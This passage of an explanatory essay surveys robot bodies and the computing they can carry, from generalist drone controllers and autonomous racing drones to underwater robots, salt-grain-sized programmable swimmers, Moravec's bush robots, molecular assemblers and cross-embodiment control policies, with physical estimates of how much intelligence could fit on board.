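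The ten real aircraft weighed from 32 grams to 2.4 kg, the heaviest while carrying water bottles, and eight of them were commercial models that cost between $49 and $500. The researchers hit drones with a tool, swapped some of their propellers for mismatched ones, and flew outdoors in gusts of 10 metres a second. Even on the weakest chip, RAPTOR used less than 10% of the available computing power. RAPTOR can fly almost any quadrotor, yet it was only slightly less accurate than a policy that the same three researchers had earlier trained for a single small drone, the Crazyflie. On a fast figure-eight with that drone, RAPTOR's typical error was 19 cm, against 17 cm for the specialised policy.

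But RAPTOR can only fly an aircraft to a place, or along a path, that a person or another program has chosen. It has no camera and assumes a flat, symmetrical quadrotor. *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (Konstantaropoulos, Rehberg and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy on much odder bodies, with tilted rotors in uneven positions. The policy received numbers describing how strongly each rotor pushes and turns the body, adjusted for the body's mass and resistance to turning. In simulation, it had to fly 1,024 different bodies along a looping path. A body counted as a success if it finished without crashing.

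| Controller | Success with six rotors | Success with four rotors |
|---|---|---|
| A separate policy for each body | 98% | 97% |
| One policy with a description of the body | 85% | 80% |
| One policy without a description | 38% | 58% |

The form of the description matters a great deal. When the six-rotor policy got only the raw positions and angles of the rotors, it succeeded 54% of the time. So 31 of the 47 percentage points it gained came from giving it the physics in a more useful form.

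The policy also flew three real six-rotor drones, including a lopsided one, with mean errors of 13 to 21 cm. A network trained for six rotors can't fly a drone with four, and few buyers would accept a controller that crashes about one body in seven. But the researchers trained each policy, including those for single bodies, in five minutes on one graphics card. Somebody who invents a strange six-rotor drone can therefore train a controller for it in minutes, so being hard to control is no longer much of a reason to avoid unusual aircraft. Most drones are still flat because flat ones are simple to build.

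All these aircraft obey the same equations, so they are weak evidence about policies that also have to run arms and legs.

### Drone racing

Racing is a much harder test of on-board computing, which is computation done inside the robot. Human racers wear goggles that show video from the drone's camera, and for years they easily beat autonomous drones. In 2016, at the first of a series of autonomous races, the top speed was 0.6 metres a second, slower than walking. In 2022, a drone called Swift won races against champion pilots on an indoor track, reaching about 22 metres a second. Its developers, who published the result in 2023, had trained part of its software using a motion-capture system, a set of external cameras that track the drone.

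A drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout tournament against three human world champions in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. It weighed 966 grams and had one camera. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that one neural network picked out the square gates in the camera image, and other software worked out the drone's position from them. A second network turned that position into motor commands 500 times a second. This control network had three layers of 64 units and ran on the flight controller's small chip. The vision software needed a bigger computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin NX, which typically draws 10 to 25 watts.

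The drone was clearly faster than the pilots. It flew two laps in about 16.6 seconds, and the best human time in the knockout results is 19.14 seconds. None of the three pilots recorded a finishing time against it, although the results also list no time for the drone in the final.

The software of the drone in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* compared the camera picture with a stored map of the gates, although the article reports that the drone had no preloaded map. The drone also couldn't detect other aircraft. In a separate race between four AI drones, it took off first, caught up with the slower ones and flew into one of them.

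In January 2026, Minchan Kim of South Korea beat an autonomous drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute by five races to four (Dajani, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). The institute's team had set the championship's fastest autonomous lap, at 12.032 seconds (ITWeb, *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight*, 2026), but its drone clipped a gate in the deciding race and didn't recover. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the team, said that, unlike the drone, Kim could recover from mistakes. Unfamiliar lighting could confuse the drone's camera, and air disturbed by another drone could make it lose control.

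The AI Grand Prix, founded by the American defence company Anduril, is a drone contest without human pilots. Every team gets the same drone, and nobody knows exactly where the gates will be. According to Brejlová, in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, about 3,000 teams entered and ten reached the final, due in Ohio by mid-December 2026. In the semi-final in California, a Kazakh team's drone flew at full speed into the frame of the first gate. A Czech team's drone, which one of its makers compared to a robot vacuum cleaner, came ninth out of fifteen by finding one gate, flying slowly through it and only then looking for the next.

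### Larger models on board

A racing drone can't follow an instruction like "find the damaged building behind the clock tower." It would need something like a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns images and instructions into robot movements. These models are far larger than RAPTOR and usually need more computing power than a drone's computer has.

*OpenFlyV2* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a billion-parameter model that runs on a drone's computer, the same type the Delft racer uses. The model has nearly 500,000 times as many parameters as RAPTOR and plans the next twelve points of the flight ten times a second. The researchers used only simulation to train it to fly, then sent it on 100 real flights with instructions to reach one or two landmarks. It succeeded in 48. Four rival models did worse in simulation and couldn't run on the drone's computer.

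A delivery company couldn't use a drone that gets lost half the time, but the model interpreted what it saw very well. In tests such as judging distances and describing aerial scenes, it did about as well as GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that runs in a data centre and has since had successors. It correctly located 67.1% of described targets, compared with 61.6% for GPT-5.5. A small model can evidently match a much larger one on a narrow range of tasks, which may be all a drone's owner needs.

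Developers can also fit bigger models on the same hardware. *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (2026) describes drones that carry a compressed model with four billion parameters. Optimisation cut the time needed to produce one token, a word or part of a word, from 0.508 seconds to 0.062. A 20-token answer still takes 1.24 seconds, during which a drone flying at 10 metres a second travels more than 12 metres. A separate, faster component therefore steers the drone and helps it avoid collisions while the language model works.

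The alternative is to leave the model on the ground and send it pictures by radio. Distance adds little delay, since a radio signal covers 10 km in about 33 millionths of a second. But Liu and colleagues point out that the drone then depends on the link. It can hover while it waits for an answer, but this slows the mission. Hills and buildings can block the signal, and an enemy can jam it.

### Communication under water

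Salt makes seawater conduct electricity. A radio wave makes currents flow in the water, which turn the wave's energy into heat. For frequencies up to a few million hertz (cycles per second), the wave shrinks to 37% of its strength over about 250/√*f* metres, where *f* is the frequency in hertz. At a million hertz, in the AM radio band, that distance is 25 cm, so less than a thousandth of the wave's strength is left after two metres. Wi-Fi uses much higher frequencies and fades within centimetres. At 10,000 hertz, the distance is 2.5 metres, but a signal at such a low frequency carries very little data and needs an enormous transmitting antenna.

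Blue-green light does better over short distances. It can carry plenty of data for tens of metres in clear water, but much less far in a muddy harbour. Many underwater robots instead trail a cable, which carries the data but limits how far they can travel.

Over longer distances, underwater machines use sound, which travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second. A message takes 6.7 seconds to cover 10 km, so the sender waits at least 13.3 seconds for a reply. A vehicle moving at 1.5 metres a second travels 20 metres in that time. The founders of the Czech drone team, who used to work on streaming video games, told Brejlová that players notice a delay unless it stays below 30 milliseconds. Somebody steering an underwater robot from 10 km away would face a delay more than 400 times as long.

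Sound also carries little data. Water absorbs high frequencies much more than low ones, so a long-range signal has to fit into a narrow band of low frequencies. Echoes from the surface and the seabed arrive late and blur the next part of the message. An acoustic modem might send a few thousand bits a second over several kilometres. At 5,000 bits a second, one 100-kilobyte photograph takes 160 seconds to send. An AI in a data centre could use such a link to send a submerged robot a new destination, but not to steer it around a wreck.

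### A glider and a submarine

An underwater vehicle that is out of contact has to make its own decisions, but for some jobs those can be very simple. In 2009, a Rutgers University glider called the Scarlet Knight crossed the Atlantic from New Jersey to Spain in 221 days. It was torpedo-shaped and a little over two metres long, with short wings and no propeller. It changed its buoyancy slightly to sink or rise, and the wings turned part of that vertical movement into forward motion. Every so often it surfaced to fix its position by GPS and exchange messages by satellite. People on shore chose the route. Between contacts, the glider could hold a heading, turn at the top and bottom of each dive, and surface if something went wrong.

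Underwater gliders can run for months because they use very little power. A battery that powers a glider for 221 days at an average of, say, 2 watts would power a 100-watt computer for less than four and a half days. Water supports the computer's weight, which air doesn't, but the computer still needs a source of energy.

The Orca is an uncrewed submarine that Boeing builds for the US Navy. It is about 26 metres long with its payload section, and it runs on batteries that a diesel generator recharges near the surface. Boeing gives its range as 6,500 nautical miles, or about 12,000 km. The Navy received the first one in December 2023 and wants to use the type for jobs such as laying mines. People set the mission, and the Orca can follow a planned route, avoid obstacles and manage its batteries on its own. Little is publicly known about what else its software can decide.

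A submarine this size could carry far more computing than any small drone, and it has more reason to because it spends long periods out of contact. Of all the machines on Son's list, a large submarine may be the most natural one to carry an advanced AI. It would also be among the hardest to stop, because an order to return might not reach it.

### Following instructions under water

*USIM and U0* (2025) reported that vision-language-action models for underwater robots were still extremely rare in late 2025, mainly because underwater scenes look so different from those on land. The paper used a simulator to create training examples for a small underwater robot called the BlueROV2, fitted with an arm. It then trained a model, U0, to estimate the position of its target as well as choose its movements.

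Water makes control harder too. *AquaWAM* (2026) explains that inertia, buoyancy, drag and currents keep acting on a vehicle after a command has ended. The paper compares its model with six others, four of which carry out 1.6 seconds of movement at a time without checking the result along the way. A current of half a metre a second carries a vehicle 80 cm in that time. AquaWAM's model instead predicts the outcomes of possible actions before choosing one.

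*UnderwaterVLA* (2025) reports real-robot tests of a system with one part that reasons about the mission and another that handles immediate control. The robot identified 51 of 60 letters (85%) and reached an object in four of five trials (80%). An earlier system scored 66% and 60% on these tasks, but in simulation, so the results aren't directly comparable. The object test also had only five trials, and one more failure would have lowered the new system's score to 60%.

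The best evidence so far is *NereidVLA* (November 2026), which describes a model that first learned to recognise objects and spatial relations from about two million marine examples, then used expert routes in a simulator to learn to move. In a laboratory pool where it had never trained, it succeeded in 78.75% of trials, compared with 47.50% for InternVLA-N1, a general navigation model. However, a pool is an easy environment for a robot because it has no tides, shipping or storms. *UnderwaterVLA* leaves full-scale trials in the open ocean for future work.

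Specialised models seem to have an advantage under water for now. *AquaWAM* reports that U0 beat three general robot models trained on the same examples, so its advantage probably came from the added task of locating the target. NereidVLA's advantage probably came from its marine training. Neither result rules out that a general model could do as well with enough marine training data.

### How much intelligence could fit on board

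Flying and swimming robots already range from a 32-gram quadrotor to a 26-metre submarine, and their bodies differ for physical reasons that would still apply to a superintelligence. Their onboard intelligence is narrow. RAPTOR can balance almost any quadrotor but has no vision. The Delft racer could outfly a champion, but it had no way to detect other drones. Even OpenFlyV2, which can discuss what its camera shows, missed its destination in half its flights.

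A frontier language model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time, needs far too much power to run on a small drone. Suppose it needs eight data-centre chips at 700 watts each, or 5,600 watts in total. That is about 90 times what the 1 kg drone uses to hover. Cutting it to 10 watts would require a 560-fold improvement in efficiency, or about nine doublings. If efficiency doubled every two years, this would take about eighteen years. Better chips and smaller models could contribute, and AI that speeds up research could shorten the wait considerably.

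A superintelligence might not need to be on board, however. It could design a tiny policy to fly each body, even where no signal reaches. There would still be Son's many kinds of robot, but most of the intelligence would be used before they left the factory. RAPTOR already works a little like this. The network that flies was taught by 1,000 others, each about 55 times as large, and none of those needs to be on board.

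## Micro-scale machines

Son also predicted microscopic robots, which have much tighter limits than small drones. Even the lightest drone that RAPTOR flew carried a battery and a chip that could run a neural network. A robot less than a millimetre long has no room for a useful battery and very little for a computer, but engineers have built some that run their own programs.

### A swimming computer

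In December 2025, *Science Robotics* published work by teams at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Michigan on a robot that measures about 0.2 by 0.3 by 0.05 millimetres. *Penn and Michigan Create World's Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* (Penn Engineering, 2025) describes it as smaller than a grain of salt. *Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute* (Lassiter, Lee et al., 2025) puts its volume at a ten-thousandth that of the previous smallest digitally programmable robot.

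The robot is a silicon chip with platinum electrodes. Solar cells on the chip turn light from a lamp into about 100 nanowatts (billionths of a watt) of power, and swimming uses about 60 nanowatts. The 1 kg drone in the earlier example needs about 600 million times as much power to hover.

Transistors leak a little current even when they are off, and modern ones leak too much to run on so little power. The researchers therefore chose an older type that leaks less. This kept the processor's leakage below 15 nanowatts, but older transistors are bigger, so fewer fit. The memory holds 32 instructions of 11 bits each and 16 numbers of 8 bits each. Four 8-bit registers hold the numbers in use, which brings the total to 512 bits, enough for 64 letters of plain text.

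The Michigan team had only 32 instructions to work with, so it made each one do a lot. One instruction measures the temperature, and another runs the electrodes for a chosen number of cycles. A second lamp sends the program as a series of flashes. The series begins with a passcode, which stops random flickers from overwriting the memory. Each type of robot has its own passcode, so one lamp can send different programs to different types. Once a robot has its program, it needs only light from outside.

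To swim, the robot passes a current between its electrodes. The current moves charged particles in the surrounding liquid, which drag the water along, and the flow carries the robot. Each of the four electrodes can be positive or negative, which gives 16 combinations. Two of these do nothing, because all four electrodes have the same charge. The other 14 make the robot move straight, move sideways, follow an arc or turn.

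The robot is very slow. Lassiter and colleagues measured speeds of 3 to 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) a second, so it takes one to two minutes to travel its own length. A full turn takes at least 20 minutes. The Independent's *Scientists create robot the size of a grain of salt* gives a much higher top speed of one body length a second. The lab's earlier robots reached nearly a millimetre a second at a higher voltage, so a faster version seems possible.

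The researchers tested the robot's independence with a simple program, similar to the rule bacteria follow to find food. The robot measured the temperature repeatedly and compared each reading with the last. If the water had become colder, it swam in an arc, and if the water had become warmer, it turned on the spot. When the researchers cooled its surroundings, the robot wandered until it found a warmer patch.

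The robot can also report the temperature to within about 0.2°C. It switches its electrodes so that its jerky movements encode the reading in binary, and a camera on a microscope records them.

Penn Engineering says the robots cost a penny each, but the paper gives that figure as an estimate for mass production. The robots from the test run cost up to a dollar each. They swam in a shallow dish of very dilute hydrogen peroxide, where conditions are very different from those in a blood vessel. Daniel Goldman, a physicist at Georgia Tech, compared the test conditions of an earlier version to a kiddie pool, according to GRASP Lab's *This tiny swimming robot can think for itself* (2024).

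*Scalable reflective communication for microscopic electronics* (Campbell, Skelil and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes a faster way for tiny chips to send data. Each chip has a patch of polymer that reflects more or less light depending on the voltage. The chips measure 150 by 200 micrometres and blink faster or slower as the temperature changes. A patch can switch about 10,000 times a second, and one still worked after 1.1 billion cycles, though its signal had faded by about 90%. These chips don't swim, but a future robot could carry the same patch.

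### Why a small swimmer can't row

An engineer can't make a tiny submarine by shrinking a large one, because water behaves differently at that scale. The Reynolds number measures how strongly a moving body's inertia counts against the stickiness, or viscosity, of the fluid:

Re = *ρvL* / *μ*

Here *ρ* is the fluid's density, *v* the speed, *L* the body's length and *μ* the viscosity. Water has a density of 1,000 kg per cubic metre and a viscosity of about 0.001 pascal-seconds. A vehicle one metre long moving at one metre a second has a Reynolds number of 1,000,000. For a 0.2 mm swimmer at 0.2 mm a second, the number is 0.04. At the speeds that Lassiter and colleagues measured, it is about 0.001.

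A swimmer can push off and glide when its Reynolds number is high, but when the number is far below one, it stops almost as soon as it stops pushing. Marc Miskin, who leads the Pennsylvania team, told The Independent that at this size "pushing on water is like pushing through tar."

In his 1977 paper *Life at Low Reynolds Number*, the physicist Edward Purcell explained why a scallop couldn't swim without inertia. A scallop swims by opening its shell slowly and snapping it shut. Without inertia, the distance it moves depends only on the sequence of shapes it makes, not on how fast it makes them, so closing the shell exactly undoes the effect of opening it. Any stroke that looks the same forwards and backwards fails for the same reason, and a body with only one hinge can't make any other kind.

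Bacteria get round Purcell's problem by turning a corkscrew-shaped tail. A paddle with two hinges also works if it bends the first hinge, bends the second, straightens the first and then straightens the second, because that sequence is different when run backwards. Researchers at Cornell University used this in an array of 54 tiny paddles, according to Gazeta.ru's *Микророботы впервые научились сообща менять окружающую среду* (2026). Two temperature-sensing circuits coordinate the paddles and reverse the flow when the liquid gets hot enough. But the paddles sit in a fixed array, as Gazzetta.gr's *Μικρορομπότ εμπνευσμένα από τερμίτες και πυγολαμπίδες* points out, so they are a pump and not a swarm of robots. The Pennsylvania robot avoids Purcell's problem by having no moving parts.

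Energy storage is the other reason for a different body. *An Autonomous Subgram SMA-Based Swimmer* (2026) describes a 900-milligram robot that swims on the surface of water for just over 18 minutes on a 507-milligram battery. A lithium-ion battery as big as the Pennsylvania robot would hold about 6 millijoules, enough to run that robot for less than a day, whereas it can work for months with a lamp overhead.

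Many tiny robots carry no computer. *Field-Driven Active Matter Physics and Material Applications* (2026), for example, describes how magnetic fields can steer bacteria or stem cells that have magnetic material attached. The equipment that makes the decisions is outside the robot and can be any size. So there are already several kinds of body at this scale, none of which would work as a larger robot. But the Pennsylvania robot is a small example of the opposite trend, because the same body can do different jobs when someone reprograms it.

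### Could a superintelligence fit inside?

Nobody knows how large a superintelligence would be, so this estimate uses a language model with 100 billion active parameters (those used for each token) as a stand-in. The model does one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or 200 billion operations per token. A data-centre chip that draws 700 watts and does 10¹⁵ operations a second uses 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, so one token takes about 0.14 joules.

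At 100 nanowatts, the robot would need more than 16 days to produce a token, and it couldn't swim in the meantime. An answer of 700 tokens, or about 500 words, would take 31 years.

More power would help, up to a point. The table shows roughly how long a token would take under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Power | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's present power supply | 100 nanowatts | 16 days |
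| Solar cells cover its entire top in full sunlight | 7 microwatts | 5.5 hours |
| The robot runs 10°C hotter than the water around it | 7 milliwatts | 20 seconds |
| Present power supply, with a computer near the Landauer limit | 100 nanowatts | 6 seconds |

The third row is about heat. A laser could supply more power, but a body this small can release only about 7 milliwatts into still water before it is 10°C hotter than its surroundings. That would be hot enough to harm many living cells nearby.

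The last row uses a limit from physics. In 1961, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An ordinary operation erases many bits, so suppose it erases 1,000. The minimum is then 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per operation, or 1/240,000 of what today's chips use. The limit applies only to erasing, so a computer that erased fewer bits could use even less.

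Efficiency would have to double about 18 times to close that gap, twice as many doublings as it would take to run a frontier language model on a small drone. Nobody knows how to build such a micro-scale machine, but it wouldn't violate Landauer's limit.

The robot also has too little storage. At 8 bits per parameter, the model takes up 800 billion bits, and the robot's memory holds 512. The best flash memory stores about 28 billion bits per square millimetre, so a flash chip with the robot's area could hold about 2 billion bits. That is about 1/400 of what the model needs, and the chip would leave no room for a processor.

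The robot does have enough atoms to store the 800 billion bits, though. If its whole volume were memory, each bit would have a cube about 16 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide, containing more than 200,000 atoms. In a 1959 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman allowed 100 atoms per bit and calculated that all the world's books would fit into a cube 1/200 of an inch wide, which is smaller than the robot. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* recounts that Feynman knew 100 atoms would be enough because DNA uses about 50 per bit. The page is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

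Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated in *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (Moravec, 1995) that the equivalent of a human brain would fit in under 10¹⁵ bits. At Feynman's density, the robot could hold nearly twice that.

A robot the size of a bacterium has too few atoms to store the model, even at one bit per atom. A solid cube one micrometre wide has about 50 billion atoms, which would hold only a sixteenth of it. The Bekenstein bound, the ultimate limit on information, is far looser. By Moravec's figures, it allows a million bits in a hydrogen atom, but nobody has any idea how to build such a memory. A superintelligence the size of a salt grain is an extremely hard engineering problem, but one the size of a bacterium is probably impossible unless intelligence needs far fewer bits than today's models use.

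Much smaller programs could fit quite soon. Lassiter and colleagues estimate that a newer manufacturing process could give the robot nearly 100 times as much memory, if engineers can keep the leakage low. That would be about 50,000 bits, enough for a network of RAPTOR's size at 16 bits per parameter. The 40 nanowatts left over from swimming would power about 14 decisions a second if the robot's chip were as efficient as a data-centre chip, though a low-leakage chip may not be. That rate should be enough for a robot that takes a minute to travel its own length. As with drones, a superintelligence could write such programs in advance, and it could also send new ones by light from a large computer nearby.

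### Moravec's bush robot

A small machine could also stay attached to a big one. Moravec (1980), in *Bush Robots*, imagined a robot like a tree, whose trunk splits into branches that keep splitting until they end in near-microscopic fingers. He got the idea by extending a pattern in evolution. Worms are shaped like sticks and handle objects badly. Animals with legs are sticks with smaller sticks attached, and hands add even smaller ones.

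In Moravec's example of a branching robot, every branch splits into two branches of half its size. After 20 splits there are 2²⁰, or about a million, fingers. If the trunk is a metre long, each finger is about a micrometre long. Small things can move back and forth faster than large ones, so the fingers could make about a million movements in the time the trunk makes one. Moravec thought the robot could reach into a delicate machine, feel where all the parts were and rearrange them almost instantly.

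The design deals with the shortage of power and computing. Halving a branch's length divides its mass by eight, so a branch two levels closer to the trunk has 64 times the mass of a branch at the tip. It supports four tip branches, so each can draw on 16 times as much battery and computing hardware as it could carry itself. Moravec later suggested in *Robot Bushes* that the trunk should do the elaborate planning while the fingers react quickly by simple rules. A superintelligence could run in the trunk or be connected to it, so it wouldn't have to fit into a finger.

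*Robot Bushes* also contains some useful mathematics. If each branch splits into *B* smaller ones, each *S* times as long, the bush has a fractal dimension of

*D* = log *B* / log(1/*S*)

The 1980 design has *B* = 2 and *S* = ½, so *D* = 1. Its million fingers, each a micrometre wide, would cover only a square millimetre if they lay side by side. With *S* = 1/√2, *D* rises to 2. Getting from a metre to a micrometre then takes 40 splits, but this produces about a trillion fingers, enough to cover a square metre. When *D* is above 2, the fingers start to get in each other's way. The weight of everything growing from a branch also rises with *D*, from a third of the branch's own weight when *D* = 1 to 2.4 times its weight when *D* = 2.

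In 1980, Moravec thought that building a 20-level bush might take about fifteen years if mechanical engineering improved as fast as electronics, doubling its capabilities every year. Mechanical engineering improved more slowly, and nobody has built one. The joints are a large part of the difficulty, since every branch needs several motors and force sensors, and someone has to make and repair millions of them. Very small fingers also tend to stick to whatever they touch.

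If a bush robot did work, it would count against Son's claim that there will be many kinds of body, because it could walk on its branches, detach smaller robots and do without special tools. A caption in *ROBOT* (Moravec, 1998) calls it the "ultimate in physical bodies", run by a mind a million times as powerful as a human's. But *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) predicted that worker machines would become ever more varied in size, shape and function, until they were more diverse than life on Earth. The 1993 forecast seems more likely. A bush robot could probably dig a trench or carry freight, but its millions of delicate fingers would make it an expensive machine for either job.

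### Small bodies and fast minds

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, used the same rule about size and speed in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. It describes a world run by "ems", computer copies of human brains, which nobody has yet made. If two limbs have the same proportions and materials but one is half as long, the shorter one naturally swings or bends back and forth in half the time. A shorter body therefore needs a faster mind to control it. A person shrunk a thousandfold would be under 2 mm tall and would need a mind a thousand times as fast as ours to move as gracefully.

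The fast mind would be very hard to fit into the small body. Shrinking the body a thousandfold divides its volume by a billion, while running the same mind a thousand times as fast takes about a thousand times the power, so the power needed in each cubic millimetre rises a trillionfold. The mind could run outside the body, but it would have to be nearby. A human reaction time of a fifth of a second becomes a fifth of a millisecond, in which light can make a round trip to a computer at most 30 km away, and at that distance there is no time left for thinking.

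Hanson's rule works when stiffness and inertia determine how fast a limb moves, but it fails for the Pennsylvania robot, whose speed depends on viscosity. That robot is thousands of times shorter than a person but takes 20 minutes to turn round, so a much slower mind would be enough. A tiny machine may need fast control if it flies or runs, but hardly any if it swims.

### Molecular machines

The smallest bodies anyone has seriously proposed are machines the size of large molecules. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler described "assemblers", which would build objects by positioning reactive molecules precisely. Some would build copies of themselves. If assemblers worked, they could make almost anything cheaply, including other robots.

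Living cells already contain molecular machines. If Anyone Builds It describes kinesin, a protein that walks along fibres inside cells and drags cargo behind it, taking up to 200 steps a second. Each step is about 8 nanometres, so it covers up to 1.6 micrometres a second, not far below the speed of the Pennsylvania robot. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, are close to being general-purpose factories, because they build whatever protein their instructions describe. A single-celled alga is a solar-powered factory that can copy itself in less than a day.

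Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence could do much better than this. Evolution works by small changes, each of which has to be useful by itself, so it misses designs that need several changes at once. A nerve in the giraffe's neck runs from the brain down to the heart and back up to the throat, because the layout made sense in fish and evolution never started over. They apply the same reasoning to materials. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond. Weakly held molecules are easier for evolution to adjust, they say, but a designer could use stronger bonds.

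This explains why better machines might be possible even though nature hasn't made them, but it is weaker evidence that any particular one would work. Weak bonds are also useful. Kinesin has to let go of its fibre at every step, and the fuel molecule that powers the step supplies only about a sixth of the energy needed to break a carbon-carbon bond. A machine made of diamond would need a different way to grip and release.

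Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in a 2001 *Scientific American* article that Drexler's assemblers were impossible. He said an assembler would have to hold many atoms around the reaction site at once to control a chemical reaction, and its fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit. He also said the fingers would be too sticky, because an atom would often bond to the finger and not come off.

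Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes assemble molecules without them. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, and the molecules would then react by ordinary chemistry. When *Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange between them in December 2003, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he said that enzymes work in water, and that nothing that lives in water can make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Drexler answered that his factories would need neither enzymes nor water, because machinery would control which molecules met.

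Drexler has the stronger argument about fingers. In the same year, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues at Osaka University used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, by mechanical contact alone. But they worked in a vacuum at about −195°C, one atom at a time. Smalley's question about what chemistry a dry factory would use is still a good one, because nobody has built even a simple version of such a factory.

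Smalley calculated that an assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make about 30 grams of material. Only self-copying solves this, because sixty doublings turn one assembler into more than 10¹⁸, which could do the same work in under a millisecond if they had enough raw material and could get rid of the heat. An alga that doubled every day would reach that number in two months, but it would run out of light and food long before then.

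The safest conclusion is that a superintelligence could make much better use of wet molecular machines, like those in cells, while dry ones remain uncertain. Even with only wet machines, Son's forecast about bodies could prove too cautious. Nearly the same ribosome builds the proteins of porcupines, fruit flies and bacteria, so a new kind of body doesn't need new machinery to build it. If cells could build bodies from instructions written by a superintelligence, the design cost in the earlier break-even example might almost disappear, at least for bodies that can grow.

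## One control model trained across many robot bodies

Engineers have usually had to train a new policy, or control model, for each new kind of robot body. They collect examples on one robot, train a policy on those examples, and start again with the next robot. Cross-embodiment training could save much of this work by training one policy on data from many different robot bodies.

If training one control model across many robot bodies succeeds, unusual bodies will become cheaper to develop, because developers won't have to solve the control problem from scratch for each one. Success would also weaken the argument that humanoids will dominate through lock-in, because other machines could learn from data collected by humanoids. At the extreme, one model could run every machine on Son's list.

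### The same numbers, different movements

A policy outputs a list of numbers whose meaning depends on the robot. A two-armed robot might need 14 joint angles twenty times a second, while a wheeled robot needs only a point to drive to, four times a second. The same number, such as 0.1, may set a position on one arm and a speed on a similar one. Inputs differ too, since some robots have three cameras and others have only sensors in their joints.

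A small example shows the problem. Imagine two arms that can move only forwards, backwards, up and down. Arm A has a shoulder and an elbow, with two links of 50 cm. Arm B also has a wrist, and its links are 40, 40 and 20 cm long. If the links have lengths *l*₁, *l*₂ and *l*₃, and each joint turns its link by an angle *θ* from the line of the link before it, the hand's forward distance from the shoulder is

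*x* = *l*₁ cos *θ*₁ + *l*₂ cos(*θ*₁ + *θ*₂) + *l*₃ cos(*θ*₁ + *θ*₂ + *θ*₃)

The height is the same sum with sines, and arm A has no third term. If both arms receive the command "shoulder 0°, elbow 90°", arm A's hand ends up 50 cm forward and 50 cm up. Arm B's hand ends up 40 cm forward and 60 cm up if its wrist stays straight. The hands are 14 cm apart, which is enough to miss a cup. A policy trained on arm A also has no output for arm B's wrist.

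### Open X-Embodiment

One fix is to have the policy specify where the hand should go, such as 50 cm forward and 50 cm up, and let each arm's own software calculate the joint angles. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) tried a rough version of this on a large scale. They pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, with more than a million recorded movements by 22 robots, and trained policies on the data from nine robot arms. Seven numbers controlled each hand: three for its position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. But the researchers didn't convert the datasets to a common coordinate system, and some datasets gave positions while others gave speeds, so the same seven numbers could still produce very different movements.

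Pooling helped most where data was scarce. RT-1-X, a small model with 35 million parameters, beat the laboratories' own methods on four of five small datasets, and its average success rate was 50% higher. Pooling hurt on a Google robot that already had plenty of data, where RT-1-X succeeded in 73% of trials, against 92% for the same network trained on that robot alone. RT-2-X, a much larger model with 55 billion parameters, scored 91%, so the small network probably lacked the capacity for so many robots.

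The best evidence that one robot can learn from another came from testing the Google robot on skills that appeared only in data from a different arm, the WidowX. The robot succeeded 75.8% of the time with RT-2-X, compared with 27.3% with a model of the same size trained without the other robots' data. When the researchers removed the main WidowX dataset from RT-2-X's training, the success rate fell to 42.8%. But they didn't test any robot that was missing from the training data, and every robot in the experiments was an arm.

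### A separate output layer for each kind of robot

A robot dog can't use a command meant for a hand, so Doshi, Walke and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Cross-Embodied Learning*, gave their policy, CrossFormer, four output layers. A shared transformer with a common way of handling images and joint readings does most of the processing, then passes its results to one of these layers. The layers produce 7 numbers for a single arm, 14 for a pair of arms, 12 for a four-legged robot and 2 for a wheeled one. In the example, arm A would have a layer with two outputs and arm B a layer with three.

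Doshi and colleagues trained CrossFormer, a network with 130 million parameters, on 900,000 recorded movements from 20 robots. In tests on real robots, its average score was 73%, against 67% for networks of the same design trained on one robot's data. The researchers concluded that pooling the data had done no harm but hadn't yet produced significant transfer between bodies. Perhaps CrossFormer learned several skills separately, since picking up a cup and walking on four legs have little in common.

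CrossFormer also flew a small quadcopter without any quadcopter data in its training. The task was easier than ordinary flight because the researchers kept the height fixed and used the output layer for wheeled robots, so the policy steered the quadcopter much as it would a wheeled robot. They ran one trial in each of three places.

Separate output layers let very different robots share a network, but a robot that needs a new kind of command also needs a new output layer, which starts untrained.

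### A policy for twelve humanoids

A policy can handle new bodies more easily if it gets a description of the body as an input. In *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion*, Xue, Lin and colleagues (2026) used the same list of 32 joint slots for every humanoid. The left knee always has the same slot, and if a robot lacks a joint, that joint's slot holds a zero and is marked as one the policy can't control. Arm A's command in the example would become "0°, 90°, 0°", with the wrist marked as missing. The policy also uses a map of which joints connect to which.

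The researchers trained the policy in simulation on random variations of one template humanoid. They changed the masses, the joint positions and the directions in which the hips turn. They also locked some joints, so the number of working joints ranged from 12, which is just a pair of legs, to 32.

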